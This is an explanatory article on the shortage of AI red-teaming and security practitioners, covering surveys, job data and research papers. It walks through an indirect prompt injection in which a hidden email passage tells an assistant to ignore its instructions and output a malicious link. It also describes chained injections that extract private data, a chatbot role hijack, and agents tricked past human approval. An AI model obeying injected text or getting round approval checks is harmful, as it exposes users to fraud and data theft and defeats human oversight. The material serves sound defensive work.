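# The shortage of AI security practitioners and the effort to spread red-teaming skills

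## What AI red teams do and where the expertise sits

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, as distinct from using AI to protect other systems. Most of these systems are built around a language model. They include chatbots, coding assistants, and agents, which are programs that let a model call other software and act on a user's behalf. Testing them takes people who can attack software and also understand how machine-learning models fail, since a model's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Very few people used to have both skills. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, recalls a running joke that the whole field would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. The field has since grown, but much of the expertise is still in large technology companies and firms that sell testing, and most organisations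 now putting AI into their products are neither.

A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's or a client's system, with permission, to find weaknesses before an adversary does. Both the military and the computer security industry use red teams. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual exercise, in which security experts, members of the organisation or both plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems and working practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A "blue team" may respond to the attacks. AI red teaming applies this method to systems that contain an AI model. It covers security failures such as stolen data, and often harmful outputs, such as instructions for a crime or a bad answer to someone in distress.

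The job is still loosely defined. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, warns in IEEE Spectrum that people do not always define the concept well, and advises AI red teamers to be clear about scope and intent before they start. President Biden's 2023 executive order formally defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order, and according to CSO Online, this left standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks.

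Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks that come up constantly in this work. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model takes text from a user or a document as an instruction; the injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two terms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft's AI red team, describes a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers laid the malicious instructions over an image. The paper titles this case a jailbreak but lists the technique as prompt injection.

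### One attack from start to finish

Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into a system, an actor, the techniques, a weakness and an impact. They illustrate this with a hypothetical attack on an assistant that summarises a user's email. The team says it has used the same kind of attack in a variety of operations.

The system is the whole assistant, including the language model, the mailbox it can read and the screen that displays the summary. The actor is a scammer, whom the red team impersonates. The scammer needs only the victim's address, not a password or access to the model. He sends an email with a hidden passage that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. When the victim asks for a summary, the assistant fetches the email and passes it to the model as text, along with the developer's instructions and the victim's request. The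 weakness is that language models often fail to separate instructions from the data they are meant to work on. The model follows the scammer's passage and includes the link in a summary that the victim has little reason to doubt.

The technique is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft's testers call cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. Depending on where the link leads, a click might send the victim's data to the scammer or install malware on the victim's computer.

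Once a red team has got the link to appear, it also writes down the steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. Where possible, the testers match the attack's stages and techniques to entries in MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods (ATLAS is the one for AI systems). Traditional software flaws usually reproduce on demand. But Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, told CSO Online that the same attack on an AI system might succeed one, ten or ninety times in a hundred attempts. A tester therefore has to send the email repeatedly, under varying conditions, and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's aim.

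At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. For an attack like this one, the product team could filter incoming text, and the model's developer could train the model to put its own instructions above anything in a document. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the risk but not remove it. They advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text will produce arbitrary output and will reveal any private information in that text. On that assumption, much of the email assistant's safety depends on choices outside the model, such as whether the summary can contain live links and whether the assistant can send mail as well as read it.

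### What remains to test when the model is someone else's

A company that rents a model from a large developer still has reason to test its own application, even though the developer has already tested the model. Two applications can use the same model and be open to quite different attacks. Sherrets compares the model to a car's engine and tells clients to "red team the entire car", including the databases, payment systems and customer records that connect to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish models, which typically run on a cloud service, from systems, which build a model into an assistant, a plugin or another application.

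The first difference is the data the model handles. A model that helps with creative writing poses a much smaller risk than the same model summarising patient records. Many business assistants also retrieve company documents and pass them to the model, so anyone who can plant a document there can attempt an indirect injection. In an announcement, ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, says it tests the systems around its models for poisoned documents, extraction of the knowledge base, leaks of personal data between customers' sessions, and manipulation of an agent into exploring the internal network (Help Net Security, *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, 2026). This is a vendor's description of its own product and gives no results, but it is still a fair picture of how much testing the model's developer cannot do, because the developer has never seen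 those documents or that network.

Tools and permissions matter at least as much. *You can't firewall a conversation*, by Donnchadh Casey of F5, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, describes an incident at Lenovo. A prompt injection redefined the role of the company's chatbot, and the systems behind it then carried out the chatbot's requests without checking on the server whether they were authorised. Casey sees the flaw as leaving authorisation to the model. A better-trained model might have made the attack harder, but the missing check belonged in Lenovo's systems, where no model developer could have added it.

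Attackers can also chain small weaknesses together. In one Microsoft operation, testers used injections written in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions. They then used a cross-prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. They wrote every injection by hand. Another case had little to do with the model. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component, and a crafted file could make the server send requests to internal resources. A conventional security tester would recognise that flaw at once. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network.

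Users can trigger failures without meaning to. Salesforce gives the example of an employee who mistypes a customer's name and gets an answer about something else, or who asks for likely buyers of sneakers and gets a list sorted by assumed age or gender. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, and their team acts as both kinds of user in its tests.

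Agents have widened the gap between testing a model and testing a system. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of red teaming against deployed agents. Testers succeeded most consistently at bypassing human approval. They wore users down with requests until they clicked through, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Injection through outside content remained the most reliable way in. Microsoft says that testing the model alone will miss several of these failures because they develop over a whole task. The post rates their frequency only in words ("very high", "high"), so an outsider cannot tell how large the differences are.

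The choice of model still matters. Larger models can often interpret instructions disguised in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, while smaller models may not. Microsoft's testers also found that larger models in its Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, a useful trait that may make a model easier to jailbreak. A company that swaps one rented model for another has changed the system it tested, even if its own code is unchanged.

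### How the work grew

When Brundage and colleagues published their report in February 2018, there were many theoretical papers on how to fool machine-learning models but very little testing of systems in use. They wrote that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI "has only just begun", and pointed to a shared software library and a competition at a machine-learning conference as early efforts. Their open questions included who should run red-team exercises, what skills it takes to undermine an AI system, who has those skills, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one.

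The report also raised concerns about who would be protected. Governments and major corporations had the most to lose and could adopt defences early. Small and medium-sized firms, poorer states and individuals would need defences that were built into common technology or cost little. The report predicted that cheap defences would come either from technology giants, which would further concentrate data and power, or from non-profit organisations.

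Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, according to both Siva Kumar's SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, and the team's paper, though CSO Online puts the launch in 2019. At first the team looked for conventional security flaws and tried evasion attacks on older kinds of model, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In 2022 it got access to GPT-4 before the public did. By Siva Kumar's account, the team's tools, taxonomy and processes all stopped working, and it had to start again. The team had previously imitated hackers working for governments, but now it also had to imitate what he calls a teenager with a potty mouth, because many of the important jailbreaks came from curious people with spare time and no particular expertise.

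The team's workload grew as Microsoft released more AI products. Bing Chat came out in February 2023, followed by assistants connected to tools, databases and outside sources. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team conducted more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the number of products and the wider range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical, and the team came to rely heavily on PyRIT, an open-source toolkit it had developed to automate parts of the testing. A small firm has far fewer products to test but may have nobody to test them. Microsoft's counts of operations and products are weak evidence of the team's effect because they don't show how many serious flaws it found or how many Microsoft fixed.

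### Who has the people

CSO Online lists dedicated AI red teams at Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Microsoft has written the most detailed accounts of its own team, but they don't give its size. Siva Kumar tells SC Media readers that its members are fluent in 17 languages and include experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology. The 2025 paper has 26 authors, which only hints at the team's size because some of them may not be members.

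The mix of skills is better documented. Microsoft keeps its AI red team separate from both the people who build the technology and the company's conventional red team. Pete Bryan, the AI red team's technical lead, says the two red teams work more and more closely because agents combine ordinary software risks with those of AI. If a company of that size needs two teams for one agent, a smaller employer is unlikely to find all the necessary skills in a single recruit. OpenAI's campaigns combine external testers from diverse backgrounds with automated methods, according to IDA Ireland, the Irish state's investment agency.

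Specialist firms also have some of the expertise. IBM sells a testing service whose staff cover data science, AI red teaming and application penetration testing, the established practice of hiring people to break into software. Gray Swan, which two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in Forbes' Bosnian edition, some 15,000 security specialists use Gray Swan's testing platform, and the company has 20 large business customers.

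Such numbers are a poor guide to how many people are available for hire. One Gray Swan tester profiled by Forbes is a security engineer at a games company who took part in more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year. He or she earned $10,000, so the testing was a sideline. HackerOne counts over 750 active hackers who specialise in testing AI, but only a little over 90 of them had taken part in its AI red-teaming engagements. Both companies sell access to these crowds and have reason to present them favourably.

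Even the largest employers say they cannot cover the field alone. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Microsoft's reasons were that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations and that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical specialities now needed. The company has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming operations directly. It presents the alliance as an extension of its own team, so a firm with no testers would benefit mainly from what the laboratories choose to publish.

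## How large the shortage is and what the surveys count

Reports of a security "skills gap" can refer to any of three shortages. An employer may have too few security staff of any kind. It may have enough staff, but too few who can use AI for routine tasks such as sorting alerts. Or it may have nobody who can secure the AI systems it builds or buys. A company that needs someone to test its chatbot by attacking it has the third shortage, and hiring more analysts to monitor network traffic would not fix it.

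Most published figures concern general staffing or the use of AI. Business Standard's *86% of companies suffer cyber breaches amid crisis to find talent* reports that 2,750 IT and security leaders surveyed in 2026 by Fortinet, a security vendor, named experienced security experts as their top recruiting need. ISC2 (2026), a nonprofit that certifies security professionals, asked 856 professionals who already use AI at work how it had changed their jobs, and 65% said they had spent more time over the past year deciding when to trust or act on an AI recommendation. Neither survey measured how many people can break into an AI system.

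Villamil (2026), in *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*, uses one label for both attackers who move faster because they have AI and a lack of penetration testers who can stress-test agents. These are different problems, because every organisation with a network has to worry about faster attackers, but only those that run agents need someone to test them.

### ISC2's survey of 16,029 professionals

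The largest of these surveys is the Cybersecurity Workforce Study by ISC2 (2025). In July and August 2025, 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces answered an online questionnaire. A third of them were in the United States. 28% worked for employers with at least 10,000 people, and about 15% for employers with fewer than 100. ISC2 lists 24 job titles that cover roughly three-quarters of the respondents, and none is specific to AI. The study therefore mostly records what security generalists and IT managers think their teams lack.

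Respondents cited AI most often as a skills need (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%) and risk assessment (29%). In 2025, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs overall, up from 44% in 2024, and only 5% reported none. Staffing improved slightly, with 34% saying they had the right number of people, up from 30% in 2024.

ISC2 responded by dropping its best-known number, the global workforce gap. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that ISC2 had never before declined to publish one. ISC2 had calculated the gap by estimating from survey responses how many professionals organisations needed, then subtracting the number already at work. The gap therefore measured how many more staff employers wanted, rather than vacancies, across the whole profession. It couldn't show how many AI security specialists were missing, so dropping it loses little on that point. Staff shortages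 also persisted. The 2024 edition found 67% of respondents short of staff, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024), and applying the changes ISC2 gives for 2025 lowers that only to about 62%.

The 41% who cited AI meant different things by it. When ISC2 asked separately which AI skills professionals need, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats (42%), followed by using AI in threat modelling and risk assessment (39%). Fewer chose defending AI models from attack (35%) or securing AI in cloud and edge deployments (31%).

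ISC2 doesn't make clear who answered that question. It first attributes the answers to "respondents" and later to professionals "focused on AI skills". Its matching list of cloud skills comes from respondents "focused on cloud skills", which suggests that ISC2 put each question only to people who had picked that subject. If only the 41% who cited AI answered, the 35% who chose defending models would be about 14% of the whole sample, rather than 35%. The question was also about the skills professionals need to advance, so even the higher figure would not mean that a third of teams have nobody who can defend a model.

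When ISC2 asked hiring managers which technical skills they prioritise in recruitment, 27% named AI, slightly fewer than named cloud security. A larger share of other professionals, 44%, thought AI skills were in high demand. Employers may therefore never advertise for some of the skills their teams strongly feel they need.

ISC2 also asked about AI-related security events in the past year. At small organisations, 70% of respondents had experienced at least one and 58% more than one. At the largest organisations the figures were 52% and 44%. (Elsewhere in the study, small means fewer than 100 staff and the largest category starts at 10,000.) This might look like evidence that attackers are going after small companies' AI systems. The types of event point elsewhere:

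| Event in the past year | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as fraudulent messages, improved with AI | 40% |
| Data leakage | 25% |
| Suspected AI-powered cyberattacks | 23% |
| AI-related data breaches | 23% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | 11% |
| Theft of a model | 9% |

The most common event by far can happen to a victim that has no AI system. Only poisoning and model theft are clearly attacks on AI, and ISC2 gives no figure for prompt injection. The difference between small and large organisations is too big to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but ISC2 doesn't explain it. Perhaps a security manager at a firm of 50 people hears about every incident, while a specialist at a large bank sees only a fraction of them.

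As of late October, ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the study. In June, it announced results from a smaller survey of 995 managers involved in security training, carried out in December 2025 (ISC2, 2026). Of those managers, 47% named AI as the most pressing skill to address through training. The announcement again treats AI as a single skill and does not distinguish using AI from securing it.

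### Surveys that come closer to AI security

Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), an early study that looked at AI security on its own. Twenty-five said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. The paper takes the perspective of the engineers who build such systems and the responders who handle security incidents, and concludes that practitioners lacked practical means to protect the systems, detect attacks or respond to them. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for industry as a whole, and the study came out before companies began building products around chatbots. But it shows that organisations lacked AI security skills before the present demand for them, and that they were missing tools and procedures as well as people.

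The nearest recent equivalent is Pentera's *AI security exposure benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other senior security leaders in the US. Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences, and its employee Ryan Dory presents the results in a contributed article for The Hacker News. Half of respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top obstacle to securing AI infrastructure. Limited visibility into how their organisation uses AI came next (48%), then a lack of security tools designed for AI (36%). Three-quarters relied on older controls, such as those for cloud services or ordinary applications, and 11% had tools specifically for AI.

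Pentera asked about protecting AI, so its 50% is better evidence of the relevant shortage than ISC2's 41%, but the category is still broad. A CISO could pick "lack of internal expertise" because nobody on the team can test an agent for prompt injection, or because nobody knows how to list the AI services that staff have signed up for. The second problem calls for an administrator with some training rather than a red teamer.

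SANS Institute, which sells security training, and GIAC, its certification body, published a workforce report in March 2026. They surveyed 947 people, of whom 72% were security leaders, 16% worked in HR or recruitment and 12% did both. More than half were in North America. Respondents had to choose the bigger of two problems, and 60% chose "not having the right staff" while 40% chose "not enough staff", according to SANS Institute's *SANS Research* (2026), the release that accompanied the report. A year earlier, the two answers were four points apart.

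In the subheading of one version of the release, SANS describes this result as 60% of organisations saying that their teams "lack the right skills to defend against today's threats", but the question didn't ask that. Respondents had to choose one of two problems whether their team had minor trouble with both or a serious shortage of both, so the answers rank the problems without measuring the size of either. The answers also cover every kind of security skill, so the result would be the same if most respondents were thinking of cloud configuration.

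The report found that 34% of organisations that were adding roles had filled positions for AI or machine-learning security specialists, and 32% had added AI security engineers, so at least some employers that look for such people find them. These figures leave out organisations that added no roles, which probably include many of the smaller and poorer ones.

### Whether the obstacle is money

The surveys disagree about how far money is to blame.

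| Survey | What the question was about | Money | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2025 | Causes of skills shortages in security teams | 29% lack the budget to hire enough people | 30% cannot find people with the skills |
| SANS Institute, 2026 | Primary obstacle to closing skills gaps | 36% budget | 21% time |
| The Hacker News (Pentera), 2026 | Top obstacles to securing AI infrastructure | 17% budget | 50% lack of internal expertise |

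ISC2's respondents mentioned money about as often as a lack of candidates, and another 10% said their organisations can find suitable people but can't afford them. Dory takes Pentera's results to mean that the biggest challenges in AI security are not financial, and that many organisations are willing to invest but lack specialised skills.

Much of the conflict between the two surveys may come from their different questions. ISC2 asked why skills are missing, while Pentera asked what gets in the way of securing AI and offered missing skills as one possible answer. If a company lacks internal expertise because it loses every AI security candidate to a better-paying employer, its CISO could answer "expertise" to Pentera and "budget" to ISC2 without contradiction.

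The samples differ too. All of Pentera's respondents were senior, American and employed by larger companies. Only 4% of ISC2's respondents were CISOs, 39% were experienced staff with no management role, and two-thirds worked outside the US. People who control a budget may be less inclined to call it the obstacle. Two other surveys fit that idea. In ISC2's survey on training, 73% of managers said their training budget had risen. ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* reports that more than half of European IT and security professionals surveyed by ISACA, another professional association, expected no increase in security budgets over the next year. But seniority can't be the whole explanation, because SANS surveyed mostly leaders and budget still came first among their obstacles.

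Company size doesn't clearly explain the complaints about money in ISC2's survey either. The smallest organisations reported the fewest cuts. Hiring freezes affected 28% of them, compared with 49% of organisations with 10,000 or more staff, and 17% had laid off security staff, compared with 32% of the largest. ISC2 attributes the difference to small organisations having less to cut, which would be true of any firm that has never had a security team.

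Pentera's 17% figure looks less reassuring alongside its figures on funding. According to Pentera, 78% of the enterprises pay for AI security out of their existing security budgets and 1% have a dedicated budget for it. A CISO who can move money from another part of security may not see budget as a primary obstacle to AI work, even though that other part loses funding. A small employer with one general IT budget has less room to do this.

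The surveys asked different questions of different samples, and these differences are large enough to explain why their results disagree, though none of the published breakdowns proves that they do. To find out, someone would have to ask the same employers whether they had tried to hire an AI security tester, whether anyone suitable applied and whether they could meet the salary. Until then, Pentera's result is weak evidence that a small company's problem is anything other than money.

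### What surveys by sellers can show

All of these organisations benefit when a survey finds a skills shortage. SANS sells courses, Pentera sells testing software, and ISC2 sells certifications, including one for AI security that it is still developing. The page where SANS Institute (2026) reports a separate survey, on how security teams use AI, also advertises its course on penetration testing of AI systems. These interests don't mean that anyone made up the answers, and a sponsor has more influence over the list of options and the headline than over which options respondents choose. A finding that skills matter more than headcount is especially convenient for a training company, because an employer can buy training without creating a new post.

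Such surveys are reasonably useful for ranking concerns within a single sample, and for detecting changes when the sponsor asks similar people the same question every year. AI topped ISC2's list of skills needs in both 2024 and 2025, which is probably not purely a product of the questionnaire. The surveys are a poor measure of ability, since none of them tested respondents. The results also depend on who answers. In ISC2's survey of training managers, 94% felt their organisation's training was keeping up with or ahead of changing technology and security requirements. A few months earlier, 59% of the respondents to its workforce study had reported critical or significant skills needs. SANS attributes breaches at 27% of organisations directly to gaps in workforce capability. Respondents can know that they had a breach, but it is much harder for them to know that a more skilled team would have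 prevented it.

People may also be unaware of what they lack. O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, and its vice-president of content strategy, Mike Loukides, wrote up the results in *The State of AI Security* (2026). Only 11% were worried about prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). Loukides thinks that is low, and points to a study in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text aimed at AI systems. Someone who has never seen a hidden instruction take over an assistant is unlikely to report that their team can't test for it, so self-reports could understate this part of the shortage, regardless of the sponsor's interests. Low concern could equally be sensible in many workplaces, because two-thirds of the respondents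 use chatbots or similar assistants for research and documentation, and a chatbot that can't send email or open files can do less damage when an injection works.

Only 7% of O'Reilly's respondents said they had no skills gap. Their most common wish was to get more out of the AI tools they already had, which again concerns using AI rather than securing it. Two years earlier, O'Reilly (2024) found that 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly for new weaknesses such as prompt injection. This is one of the few survey figures that directly address the shortage of AI security skills. However, the 2024 survey covered a broader group of technology workers, so its results cannot be compared with those from 2026 to show a trend.

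### Job adverts and the missing headcount

Job adverts avoid some of these problems because they record what employers asked for. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US security postings from January to September 2026, after removing duplicates. That was 26.4% below the same months of 2025, but only about 4% below 2024. CyberSN, a staffing firm, warns that the figures count postings, not jobs or people.

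Job postings for offensive security roles fell faster than most. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that postings for penetration testers dropped by nearly half compared with 2025. CyberSN recorded falls of 26.6% for penetration testers and 12.4% for red teamers between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled over the year, to about 2,400, but they still make up only roughly 1% of all security postings, and an AI security engineer may build access controls without ever attacking a model.

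Counts of job postings depend heavily on definitions. Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief of research, said he had found more than 2,500 active postings for AI and machine-learning security engineers on job platforms on a single day in March 2026, slightly more than the 2,400 CyberSN found in nine months. Each count could be right by its own definition, but they cannot cover the same set of jobs. Lee may have searched outside the US, included duplicates or counted titles that CyberSN puts in other categories.

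The sources show a larger disagreement about overall demand. The AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded with Google, IBM, Microsoft and others, analysed data for the G7 countries from the recruitment firms Cornerstone and Indeed. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that the consortium found demand for security roles rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, and that 28.5% of postings required AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. CyberSN found that 14.6% of US postings in the first nine months of 2026 mentioned AI or machine learning, half a percentage point less than in 2025. CyberSN's share should be the higher of the two, because more adverts should mention AI than require it. The two sources cover different countries and months, which may explain part of the gap. Both also group jobs that require using AI tools with jobs that require breaking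 them.

Neither source is neutral, because CyberSN earns its money from recruitment and several consortium members sell AI products. They also don't give salaries for AI security work. Salary data would help test for a shortage, since pay should rise quickly if employers were competing for a handful of specialists.

There seems to be no count of AI red teamers. The HackerOne and Gray Swan figures cover only their own pools of testers, and the same person can belong to both. A proper count would first need agreement on who qualifies, and employers don't yet agree on how to describe the work. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, said in October 2026 that banks and hospitals still describe jobs combining AI and security very differently, and that it remains unclear which skills will matter most in AI security roles. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault,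 2026) reports that ISC2 has set up a coalition of employers, standards bodies and others to work on such descriptions. Beale hopes the coalition's first guidance for employers will be ready by spring 2027.

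## What security testers and machine-learning specialists each lack

A company that wants someone to attack its chatbot will probably start with either a security tester or a machine-learning specialist. The tester knows how to break into software but may never have attacked a model, while the specialist knows how models learn and go wrong but may never have broken into anything. In Business Insider's *AI is creating a security problem most companies aren't staffed to handle*, the AI researcher Sander Schulhoff says many organisations' security teams lack the talent to understand and fix AI risks. This is his impression rather than a count, and he has a stake in it because he teaches a course on AI red teaming. Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* links to the course in its notes to an interview with him.

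### What changes for a security tester

Most common software flaws come from a specific mistake, such as a form that accepts unchecked input or a setting that gives the wrong people access. A tester finds the mistake, a developer corrects it, and the tester repeats the attack to check that it now fails. The position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this routine works less well on a system that contains a model. It was written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, with funding from the US Department of Defense.

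Testers learn less from repeating an attack than they used to, because the same input can give different outputs. Suppose an injection works once in a hundred attempts, the low end of the range that Sherrets of HackerOne described. That rate is enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails, but a tester who tries the injection ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may report that the assistant is safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the tester needs about 300 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody changes the model in between.

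Some flaws exist only as a pattern across many outputs. A single picture of a male boss, for example, does not prove gender bias. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for this bias, their prompts described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

There is also no faulty line of code to correct. The email assistant obeyed a scammer's hidden passage because its model had been trained to follow instructions, which is also what makes it useful. Sinha and colleagues add that a failure can start with particular pieces of training data whose effect appears only much later. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that even when testers have found a prompt that produces harmful content, they have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. Testers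 can use the cause of an ordinary software flaw to work out which other inputs are dangerous, but with a model they have to search for those inputs.

Security testers have some experience with opaque systems, because they often attack closed-source programs and can see only the inputs and outputs. But people wrote those programs, and anyone with the source code could use it to explain a flaw. With a language model, even a developer who has every number inside it may be unable to explain a bad answer.

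Schulhoff says in Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He estimates that a developer who patches an ordinary bug can be perhaps 99.99% sure it is gone, and he thinks nobody can say that of a model. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues see little progress on defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Further training can make that prompt harder to find, but it can't guarantee that none exists.

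Other technologies also have flaws with no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks the attacks it knows about, makes others harder to carry out and adds layers of defence. The researchers recommend that testers handle AI flaws in a similar way, recording prompt injection as a class of weakness and each working version of it as a separate vulnerability, and allowing more time for disclosure.

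Security testers are not trained to assess some harms. Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists to help test a chatbot's effect on distressed users, and chemists or virologists to help test whether it assists with weapons. Microsoft's team has used such experts in several operations. The team found that a second model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine.

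### What machine-learning specialists lack

Machine-learning specialists are used to error rates and to systems that nobody can fully explain, but they are less likely to have planned an attack on an organisation. Much of a red team's work happens before it sends any input. The testers and the client first agree rules of engagement, which set out which systems the testers may attack, which adversaries they will imitate, what they must not do, how they will report their findings, and what legal protection they have. Someone who skips this step might fill a live database with fake orders or break the model supplier's terms. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research.

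Scoping also requires a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do. According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams often leave this vague or ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal. A researcher may work hard to get a model to reveal something that anyone could find with a web search, or pursue a small gain in attack success rate without asking what harm a successful attack would do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. For an assistant with access to customer records, this makes testing for theft of those records a much higher priority than testing whether it can be made to swear.

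The choice of tools also narrows a test. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help testers check the building's locks, but they look suspicious on testers trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may get a false sense of security. Similarly, a specialist with only a list of prompts will find only the flaws that prompts can expose.

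After scoping, testers do reconnaissance, mapping the software, the services it exposes and the other systems it can call. This lets them chain weaknesses. Microsoft's testers, for example, chained injections together to extract private user data. A machine-learning specialist could probably have written those injections, but it was harder to recognise that a list of internal function names was useful.

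Specialists may also have to give up the research habit of scoring models on fixed sets of questions. These benchmarks make models easy to compare, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, and that no set of them can fully assess a system in the setting where people use it.

### Whether to merge the two kinds of team

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* supports its account of these gaps with a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, an analysis of the target's vulnerabilities or the exploitation of ordinary software. Largely the same researchers produced both the paper and the review.

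These counts describe publications, and practice may differ a great deal. Researchers usually write papers to present a new attack, so they have no reason to mention a scoping meeting, and companies seldom publish reports of their engagements. Microsoft's AI red team does scan targets, since it lists active scanning as the first step in one of its published cases. Part of the contrast may also come from how the papers were sorted. A paper about attacking a model is likely to be classified as AI, which helps explain why every paper in that group attacks one. The missing stages are more informative, because nothing about AI prevents a team from scoping a test or scanning a network.

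Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Existing cyber teams would add people who understand models, or AI teams would add people who understand security. The main argument is that attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether through a model or a misconfigured server, so a team that tests only one of these isn't imitating a real adversary. Extending established methods should also cost less than inventing new ones, and cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

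Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI and software differ in kind and each needs red teaming designed around its own problems. People who hold this view have called for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They also worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind, even if the systems do. They add that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, so someone has to test the whole system.

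This reply is convincing about teams but much less so about institutions. A company could have one team attack the whole product and still report a jailbreak to a centre that specialises in models. The claim that the vulnerabilities are alike also fits awkwardly with the paper's own section on new failure modes and flaws that nobody can patch, though Spectre shows that the difference isn't absolute. The Software Engineering Institute also has an interest in the existing system of coordinated disclosure, since it published a standard guide to it. The paper makes an argument but reports no trial comparing merged teams with separate ones.

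*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found it unclear what AI red teaming meant and how it related to conventional red teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, treats the practice as part of the testing and evaluation that developers have applied to software for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators not to recreate methods that already exist. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think even a combined technical team is too narrow. They want teams from several professions to examine the whole life of a system, from the assumptions behind its first design to the way its owner governs it.

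Microsoft has two red teams that work closely together but have not merged. A small company with no such teams has to decide whom to hire or train first, and the answer depends partly on how many of the serious flaws in an AI product involve the model at all.

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

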